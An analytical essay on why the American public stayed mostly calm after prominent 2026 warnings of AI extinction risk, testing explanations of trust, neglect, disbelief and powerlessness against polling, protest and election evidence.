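# Public calm about AI catastrophe warnings: trust in institutions or neglect of unlikely disasters

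## What public calm could mean and how to tell the explanations apart

Many Americans tell pollsters that artificial intelligence may destroy humanity, but they still go to work and use AI chatbots. In an October 2025 survey cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of American adults called that outcome somewhat or very likely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Few people changed what they did. Calm here means little change in behaviour after a warning, whatever people say they believe. It might reflect reasonable trust that institutions will cope, a failure to take an unlikely disaster seriously, disbelief, or a sense that nothing can be done.

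### Whether a one-in-ten warning is a tail risk

A tail risk is an event that is judged unlikely but would do extreme harm. A giant asteroid impact fits this definition better than Hubinger's figure does, because one in ten is not a small chance. Spread evenly over ten years, it amounts to about a 1% chance of catastrophe in any given year, if none has happened before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

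Axios reported, though, that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, rather than a failure rate that engineers have measured. In the exchange where Hubinger gave the figure, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems improve their own successors. Anyone who accuses the public of neglecting a tail risk has to say whose probability they are using, because AI extinction is a tail risk at one in ten thousand but an ordinary, very large risk at Hubinger's number.

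### Belief, worry and action

Social psychologists separate what people believe, feel and do. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, applied this distinction to more than 50 studies of the nuclear threat and found that the three did not match. People in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and most Americans expected to die if it came. People reported fear when asked how they felt, yet most seldom thought about the subject. Most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they favoured a freeze on nuclear arms.

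Fiske compared the average citizen to a friend with cancer who had a one-third chance of dying from it and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave and adaptable, while others said she was denying reality. Her behavior alone could not show which of them was right.

Worry is hard to measure. A person can feel real fear when asked about nuclear war and then not think about it again for a month. The interviewer would miss the issue's salience, which is how readily it comes to mind and how high it ranks among the person's concerns. Asking about an issue also raises its salience during the interview, so a poll on whether AI might destroy humanity measures belief but gives little evidence of how often people think about it. Expressing support for a policy also takes little effort, which is why Fiske counted it among feelings, or at least kept it separate from action.

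Going to work and using a chatbot are weak evidence that people are ignoring the warnings, though they are often cited, because staying at home would do nothing to make AI safer. SmarterArticles lists better signs, all things people do when they hope to change an outcome: organizing mass petitions, putting sustained pressure on members of Congress, boycotting, and voting as a single-issue bloc.

People often worry about other dangers, too, without acting on that worry. Researchers who study natural hazards call this the risk perception paradox, after a 2013 paper by Wachinger, Renn and colleagues. *The Risk Perception Paradox* reviewed studies of floods, earthquakes, volcanoes and wildfires. People may know they live on a flood plain, for example, and still not prepare for a flood.

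### Four explanations and their predictions

The four main explanations of calm disagree about what people think, how much they worry and, above all, what would stir them.

| Explanation | View of the danger | Worry | What would end the calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Competent institutions will handle it | Lower among people who trust more | A failure by those institutions |
| Neglect | Real, but given too little weight | Low, with bursts after vivid events | A vivid event, for a time; a higher stated probability, hardly at all |
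| Disbelief | Improbable, or invented | Low | A warning from someone credible |
| Powerlessness | Real, and beyond one's influence | High | A means of action that looks effective |

Researchers commonly define trust as accepting vulnerability because one expects good intentions or conduct from someone else. If trust explains public calm, people who trust the authorities more should see less risk. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 hazards, from bicycles to asteroid impacts, though not AI. People with more confidence in the authorities tended to rate the risks lower, but the correlation was modest (−0.22). Squaring it shows that trust accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people in how much risk they saw.

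The correlation also doesn't show whether trust lowers perceived risk or the reverse. Trust may make a hazard look safe, or people who already think it safe may conclude that the regulators are doing well. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, criticises the field for relying mostly on surveys, which reveal little about causes, and adds that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked. At least for earthquakes, the correlation extends to behaviour. Research summarised in *The influence of new information that contradicts common knowledge about earthquake preparedness* links trust in government to less preparation as well as lower perceived risk.

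A failure by a trusted institution is a better test, because we can see whether worry follows. But most such failures are also vivid events, and the neglect explanation predicts alarm after those too. A failure that causes no immediate harm, such as years of concealed faults revealed by an audit, is a clearer test because it would be hard to attribute the alarm to frightening images.

The **neglect** explanation is that people accept that the danger exists but give it less weight than its probability and size warrant. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, attributed this to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. Wiggins imagined a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and expected most people to hold off on using it. That danger is milder than Hubinger's,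 which carries the same chance in a fifth of the time. If the guess about the reactor is right, people react differently because "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI brings to mind a program that makes daily life a little easier. Wiggins expected a long power cut or a serious data breach involving AI to move people far more than any percentage could.

An experimenter could check this by telling some people that the risk is 1% and others that it is 20%. Neglect predicts nearly the same reaction in both groups. So does disbelief, unfortunately, since a number from a source one distrusts carries no weight at any size, and the experimenter would have to ask afterwards what probability people actually hold. (People also distort small probabilities they do accept, which economists call probability weighting.)

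If people neglect unlikely disasters, their reactions to warnings should also fade. After American television showed *The Day After*, a 1983 film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, both viewers and non-viewers thought more about nuclear war, but the studies in Fiske's review found that this effect was gone within several weeks. Views on arms policy did not change. The fading fits neglect but doesn't prove it, because people who see nothing to be done about a danger also have good reason to stop thinking about it.

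Habituation is a slower process, in which people react less and less to a danger that continues, or is often announced, without doing harm. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, found it among trainers at a gym, who thought that there is always a scare and it never comes to anything. Habituation can be sensible, because each false alarm is some evidence that the alarm is unreliable. It becomes a mistake when years without harm are poor evidence about the danger. Hubinger warned about systems more capable than any that existed when he wrote, so safe years with weaker systems are only weak evidence that the more capable ones will be safe.

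**Disbelief.** People may doubt the event or the person announcing it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, doubts both, treating AI doom as a story imposed by the industry itself. People had an obvious reason to suspect the motive in September 2026, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or marketing. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) accepted that the researchers were sincere but thought their tone gave the opposite impression. Most people who expected extinction would be frantic, but the researchers discussed it in guarded, clinical prose, which made them seem less sincere than protesters who chain themselves to a company's gates.

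If disbelief explains the calm, warnings backed by personal sacrifice should persuade people when numbers do not. A researcher who resigns over the danger should change more minds than an executive who repeats the same percentage and stays. Disbelief also predicts that people will give extinction a low probability. Polls in which majorities call extinction "likely" seem to count against this, but people can easily tell an interviewer "somewhat likely" without meaning it. A bet would usually test whether they mean it, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

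**Powerlessness.** Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The best evidence that this matters comes from people who acted on the nuclear threat. In Fiske's review, antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than other Americans. They differed in thinking about nuclear war often and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent the war but that a prepared family could survive it. Both groups did what they thought would work. As with trust, the causation could run the other way, since campaigning may itself give people a sense of influence.

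High worry is the less reliable part of the prediction. One study in the review described "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, but reported little anxiety. They had stopped worrying because they had given up on the outcome. A better test is whether people act more when an effective way to act becomes available. *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, blamed activists' frightening tactics for numbing people and urged activists to appeal to more positive emotions.

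More than one of these explanations can be true of a country, or even of one person. A poll average may combine people who believe the warnings and despair with people who are unconcerned, so separating the explanations requires asking the same individuals about belief, trust and influence. The causes also reinforce one another. *Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?*, a comparison of seven countries, describes people who understand a risk, feel unable to act and pass the responsibility to others. This looks like trust from the outside, but asking whether they expect the others to succeed can distinguish the two.

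The same study mentions a motive that none of the four explanations covers. Some people accept a risk because they want what comes with it, such as those who choose to live beside a river. Chatbot users who find the product helpful may be doing something similar, though people who live beside a river mainly put their own households at risk.

### When trust is reasonable

Trust can explain calm without justifying it, because people sometimes trust for bad reasons. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards* (Nicholas, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence that an institution *can* do something from confidence that it *will*. Across the 100 studies reviewed, trust sometimes helped people withstand disasters and sometimes made them less able to.

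Reasonable trust needs evidence of both ability and intention. Evidence of ability is a record of handling similar problems. Evidence of intention lies largely in incentives, which depend on what the institution loses if it fails and whether outsiders would find out. An airline passenger has both kinds of evidence, since pilots have a long public record and will be on the plane. But a company whose own managers would die in a catastrophe may still take the risk if they expect a rival to take it anyway. For a disaster that has never happened, there is no record of success, so people can judge ability only from tests, near misses and the quality of the precautions.

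Calm is also not a fault merely because it falls short of panic, which would help nobody. A sensible response is a proportionate one, which depends on how likely the harm is, how large it is and, most of all, how much a given effort would reduce it.

### What one person's effort is worth

A 10% risk of death for all of the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts to about 800 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). If a campaign of a million people lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9%, each member's effort would lower it by an average of one in a billion.

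That barely improves the member's own chance of survival. Someone willing to pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying should value the gain at one cent. Across everyone alive, the expected gain is 8 billion × one billionth, or eight lives. A purely self-interested person should therefore stay at home, but an altruist who does so is making a mistake unless acting would require a great sacrifice.

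If the campaign as a whole goes ahead, every person on Earth gains an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of survival, worth $10,000 at the same rate, whether or not they took part. Everyone would therefore like it to succeed, but each person gains only a cent by joining. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group will often fail to pursue an interest they all share, because each receives the benefit without contributing. His remedy was a reward reserved for those who take part. Approval from friends may be one such reward, and the antinuclear activists in Fiske's review reported that the people important to them supported their activism. Low turnout at a protest is therefore poor evidence that people do not believe in the danger.

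The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and the expected gain depends on it. At one in a trillion, the gain is less than a hundredth of a life, and if the campaign has no chance, it is zero. Fiske argued that inaction over nuclear war was not irrational for people who were right that their activism would change nothing, but she added that nobody really knew whether they were right.

But if the figure is roughly right, even slight altruism would be enough to justify acting. A person who cares a thousandth as much about a stranger's death as about their own should value those eight lives at $80,000. Hardly anyone gives that much to strangers for any cause, so some of the inaction over AI may come from the ordinary limits of generosity and have little to do with how people judge the risk.

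## What Americans said and did after the AI warnings of 2026

Well before September 2026, Americans had heard that AI might end humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability or date. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

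### The September warnings

The warnings of 2026 were more specific. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post on X drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger backed him the next day with the estimate of more than 10%, and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The same week, OpenAI's board gained Paul Christiano, who had once led the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

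On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, as did Elon Musk. President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

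These warnings were a good test of whether the public would believe such claims, because it was unlikely to hear them from more credible people. Coxon had given up his job, and chief executives were asking for limits on their own products, although Anthropic's coming share sale still gave sceptics a motive to point to. According to SmarterArticles, every condition for a mass response was present and then "nothing happened". That is close to right about what people did in the first few weeks, but less accurate about what they believed.

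### What people told pollsters

In polls taken within four months of each other, the share of Americans who saw AI as a threat to humanity ranged from 27% to 73%. The low figure comes from an early summer poll of registered voters by the online magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The high figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll taken two weeks after Hubinger's post.

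The firm Public First surveyed Americans for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, while the argument between Amodei and Trump was in the news. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The table compares these results with the Yahoo News survey of October 2025 and one by YouGov (2023).

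| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concern about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
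| POLITICO/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The gap between the Yahoo News and Argument polls is the strangest, because both asked whether the outcome was likely, yet twice as many people agreed in the Yahoo News poll. Belief in extinction probably did not halve between the two, since other surveys from those months show views of AI holding steady or souring. The Argument surveyed only registered voters. It also asked about extinction, which is starker than Yahoo News's "destroy humanity", a phrase some people may take to mean the ruin of civilisation rather than the death of everyone.

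Answer scales matter as much. A "moderate" risk has no agreed size, and respondents may choose it because it sounds like the sensible middle option. POLITICO's 63% falls to 37% without the "moderate" answers, and Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% counting only the "very concerned". Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could agree with that.

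A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, points out that YouGov's question about concern is also ambiguous. People may take it to ask how concerned they are given how probable they think extinction is, but someone who thinks extinction very improbable might still answer "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

In March 2026 YouGov asked about extinction caused by "a technology", without naming AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov gets similar figures when it names AI. Some respondents were surely thinking of AI anyway, or of nuclear weapons, but these polls may partly measure a general unease about technology.

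### What a cheap answer can show

Taken literally, POLITICO's 17% means that about 45 million American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. They would be far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose figure caused the uproar. Probably few of them meant their answer as Hubinger meant his, as an estimate they had thought about and would defend. Respondents pick the answer that fits their mood about AI, and the choice has no consequences for them.

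One poll suggests how much price can affect support for data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a POLITICO poll from early 2026 in which 37% of respondents said they would support a new one in their area. Support fell to 23% when the question added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% when it added $50.

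In the polls on extinction, slowing AI involved no such sacrifice. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but few respondents would feel the slowdown directly. A pollster could ask whether people would accept a smaller pension fund, or wait some years for a better medical treatment, in return for slower and safer AI development. Support would probably fall, but it is unclear how far.

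Poll answers are still useful even when they commit respondents to nothing. Asking the same question repeatedly in the same words can show whether opinion is changing, even if nobody knows quite what the answers mean, because the flaws stay roughly constant. It can also show how groups differ. Politicians read polls, so the answers can influence them too.

### Opinion before and after September

The POLITICO poll cannot show that belief rose after the warnings without an earlier result for the same question, though SmarterArticles took it as proof that belief "rose on cue". The available before-and-after comparisons show little change. In July 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre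 NORC, a month after the warnings, in which 64% thought it was developing too fast. Because the pollsters differed and their questions were slightly different, this comparison could miss a small shift, but probably not a large rise in alarm. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm barely changed, standing at 53% in September.

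The longest series shows a similar pattern in the years before. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share "more concerned than excited" was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52% by summer 2023. It then stayed within two points of that level through June 2026. Nearly all of the rise happened in about seven months, though some accounts describe it as steady.

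Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries surveyed was 34%.

The poll results may have stayed flat because the warnings made little impression, or because people already believed them. Before Coxon resigned, a majority thought AI was moving too fast, so hearing a researcher agree gave them little reason to change their answer. The neglect explanation also predicts that a higher stated probability would hardly change people's answers. The polls do not show which explanation is right, because none measured the probability respondents had in mind before September and afterwards.

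In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about the possibility that AI could end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. Concern about AI fell to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before YouGov (2025) recorded a rise.

Liberals account for the later increase in worry. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the most recent figures as 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

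Democrats and Republicans had begun to switch positions on AI before the president's "hoax" remark. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed. Perhaps Democrats became warier of AI because a Republican administration was promoting it, in which case some of their worry about extinction reflects their opinion of the administration.

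The partisan split is still small compared with other American political divisions. In POLITICO's September poll, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted AI development paused.

That poll also gives the best direct evidence on disbelief. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Suspicion of the motive was common, as Axios had reported, but still a minority view. A person can also accept that Hubinger is sincere and think he is wrong.

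### Extinction and nearer harms

People who worry about AI mostly worry about harms other than extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In YouGov's March survey on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, roughly double the share concerned about the end of the human race.

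Concern about jobs has grown, though overall concern about AI has not changed. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract the public from these nearer harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

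The experiment is a fairly good answer to the critics, at least on the effect of a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about public calm, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading, and the response to *The Day After* in 1983 suggests that such effects can fade quickly. Their result is still evidence against the simple explanation that people disbelieved the warnings, since anyone who dismissed them altogether should not have become more concerned after reading them.

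### How AI ranked among voters' concerns

The Argument's poll is more useful than most because it asked voters both whether they thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two issues mattered most to them. While 27% thought extinction likely, only 6% picked AI as a top issue, and about 2% did both. More than nine in ten of the people who expected AI to end humanity therefore picked two other issues. Most of the voters who did pick AI did not expect extinction and were presumably thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

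Jain's title says that the 25% "don't care". Their answers cannot show that, because each voter could pick only two issues, and someone who picked grocery prices and health insurance may also care about AI. Still, it is odd to think that everyone will probably die and to rank two other issues higher.

AI's rank among voters' concerns depends on how pollsters ask, much as belief in extinction does. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and 29% named an economic issue. AI was not among the answers that at least 4% of voters gave, according to *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). In an October AP-NORC poll, respondents could call as many issues as they liked "most important", and 35% included AI, far fewer than included the economy (85%), health care (69%)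 or the war with Iran (64%), according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Critics also point to surveys in which AI never comes up. Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries covered 16 subjects, and AI was not one of them. Respondents can't rank a subject that isn't listed, so its absence is evidence of what Gallup thought worth asking about. Pew's spring survey of national problems did include another slow-moving danger, climate change. In Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026), 39% of adults called climate change a very big problem, compared with 66% for inflation. People seem to be less concerned about distant dangers of any kind than about monthly bills.

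AI could also rank low as a voting issue even among people who think it is dangerous, because voters can only act on an issue if the candidates differ on it. Daniller and colleagues asked which party people agreed with on 12 policy areas, and on AI 51% said neither. The next highest figure was 33%, for the budget deficit. Someone who feared AI but saw no difference between the parties could sensibly vote on health care instead.

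Congress had noticed the lack of public pressure over AI. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. If politicians act on what they think voters will punish them for, they have little reason to act on a fear that most people hold but few rank highly.

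### Chatbots and protests

In March, Quinnipiac University found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Yet 48% of daily users told the Rutgers researchers that they were worried about AI, so these users did not keep using it because they thought it was harmless.

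Very few people joined protests, which take more effort than answering a survey. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Protests in San Francisco, where the companies are, remained small after the September warnings. On 20 October about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office there to demand a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

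The October rally, though, was part of a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses, which was new. If every site had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200. Some sites may have drawn many more, but even 12,000 people would be a tiny number compared with public support for a pause. In a POLITICO poll a month earlier, 48% of adults, equivalent to around 130 million people, said that AI was good enough and development should pause.

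Given Olson's collective action problem, we learn more from who organised the walkout than from how many people joined it. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August, and its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. They had members, mailing lists and experience of organising protests, which groups founded by worried AI researchers had mostly lacked.

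Protesters in San Francisco wanted a halt to AI development, as a person afraid of extinction would, but they gave other reasons for it. Their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Trippenbach and colleagues had argued in 2025 that extinction messages do not mobilise people. They work in campaigning and policy, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem but also a professional interest in which message campaigns adopt. The signs fit their view but do not prove it, and the protest drew only two dozen people, a small turnout for any message.

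### Where people did organise

Americans have fought data centres harder than any other part of the AI industry. Gallup found that about seven in ten opposed having one built in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one.

These figures look very different from the early 2026 POLITICO poll, in which supporters outnumbered opponents by 37% to 28%. Opinion may have hardened during the year. But about a third of POLITICO's respondents took neither side, compared with 7% of Quinnipiac's, so POLITICO's question probably made it easier to stay neutral. Naming AI in the question may also have reduced support.

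Some Americans organised against data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states by early 2025. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres were prominent in major political races by autumn 2026. In a Gallup survey reported by EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the war in Iran.

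Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". A proposed site gets a planning hearing on a set date, and the officials who can refuse permission live nearby. Suppose 200 residents attend and together raise the chance of a refusal by 20 percentage points. Each has then raised it by one in a thousand on average. Both this figure and the earlier one-in-a-billion effect of joining a national campaign against AI extinction are invented, but they differ by a factor of a million. Olson also expected collective action to succeed in small groups, because neighbours notice who stays at home.

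The contrast fits the powerlessness explanation, but people may also organise against data centres because they care more about their bills than about a catastrophe they half believe in. A data centre threatens its neighbours' electricity bills and water, and in the early 2026 POLITICO poll 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of the 21% who chose job losses. Data centres are both easier to influence and a more immediate concern, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two motives. A fairer test would be a local vote on something that affected only the long-term danger, not anyone's bills.

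### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills rather than extinction. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favouring AI safety did well.

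The national result is weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. In July, 42% of registered voters already thought of their vote as one against Trump, whose approval stood at 34%. Groups that backed Democrats would have done well whatever they stood for. The local races and ballot measures are better evidence because they dealt with AI more directly.

The autumn's evidence suggests that trust and disbelief are weak explanations for why most of the public stayed calm. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only about a quarter of POLITICO's thought the warnings were marketing. Trust in other institutions might still explain some of the calm, but 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Neglect and powerlessness fit the evidence better, but they imply different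 things about what could change public behavior. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters, as would be expected if neglect is the main cause. If powerlessness is the larger part, a serious bill in the new Congress could make AI matter to voters without a crisis, by giving worried people something to support.

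## Whether AI companies and governments are trusted, and whether they have earned it

Few Americans can have stayed calm in autumn 2026 because they trusted the people who build AI. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. But people often use a product whose maker they distrust because they expect somebody else to check it. Most drivers, for example, know nothing about the managers of car companies and leave the crash tests to a regulator. The trust explanation therefore depends mainly on what people think of governments.

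### What Americans expect of their government

Politicians were trusted little more than the executives. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in late September about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, while nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. In July, 51% had told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI, but this is weaker evidence of distrust because some of them probably didn't know the parties' policies. In the same survey, Daniller and colleagues found that just 25% had a favourable view of Congress.

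Large majorities wanted more safeguards. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% called it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, more than the 86% who supported independent safety standards. When offered four views on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Calling guardrails important doesn't prove distrust, since passengers who trust an airline still consider maintenance important. The answers on pace are harder to reconcile with trust, because people who thought the danger was under control would have little reason to want a halt.

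*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) has the most favourable American figure. In spring 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Another survey, in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, found that only 31% trusted the government, the lowest share in any country it covered, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Its question was about responsible rather than effective regulation, which may account for some of the gap. Both surveys came before the September warnings.

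Americans who trusted the government more did worry less. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. The trust explanation predicts this pattern, but so does partisanship alone under a Republican president.

### High-trust and low-trust countries

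Other countries offer a better test because their politics differ. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 32% did not. In 19 of them, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were mainly concerned, with a gap of 35 percentage points in Greece. As with other hazards, a survey can't show whether the trust or the excitement came first.

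The trust explanation also predicts less worry in countries with more trust. The table shows both for six countries in the Pew survey.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% |
| Australia | About two-thirds or more | 49% |
| United States | 44% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% |

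India and Greece fit the prediction well, but Australians were about as worried as Greeks even though their trust was roughly three times as high. About two-thirds or more of adults trusted their own country in India, Indonesia, Israel, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa. The median share who were mainly concerned was 30% in those seven countries and 34% across all 25, which is a small difference if trust is supposed to explain public calm.

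India's figure is also odd because only 46% of adults there had heard or read even a little about AI. At least 43% therefore trusted their country to regulate something they did not report having heard of. They were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government rather than in any AI policy. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party expressed more trust. Indians' low worry about AI may simply reflect how little they had heard about it.

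People may also be judging what their government would do in an emergency rather than what it has done so far. In another international survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), only 43% of respondents thought existing regulation adequate, according to the summary in Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The two surveys covered different people, so the comparison is rough. But if both are about right, a fair number of people think today's rules are inadequate and still trust their country to regulate AI.

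### Background trust

Someone could distrust the AI companies, both parties and Congress, and still assume that somebody would step in before a disaster. They may feel that if the danger were real, the army, the courts or some agency they have never heard of would already be dealing with it. Most airline passengers similarly trust that someone has certified the engines without knowing who. This background trust is the hardest version of the trust explanation to refute, because distrust of any particular institution does not count against it.

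A person who thinks poorly of every institution can still reasonably expect to be fairly safe if the institutions fail independently. Suppose any of five institutions could stop a disaster, and each has an even chance of doing so. If their failures are independent, all five will fail only one time in 32, or about 3%. But if all five learn about the danger only from the company causing it, they will tend to fail together, and the risk could be close to one in two.

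Americans may have some background trust in their country as a whole, more than they have in the bodies that would have to act for it. In polls, 44% trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI, while 25% viewed Congress favourably and 24% had some trust in AI executives. But the questions differed and were asked up to 18 months apart, and more Americans distrusted the country on AI than trusted it.

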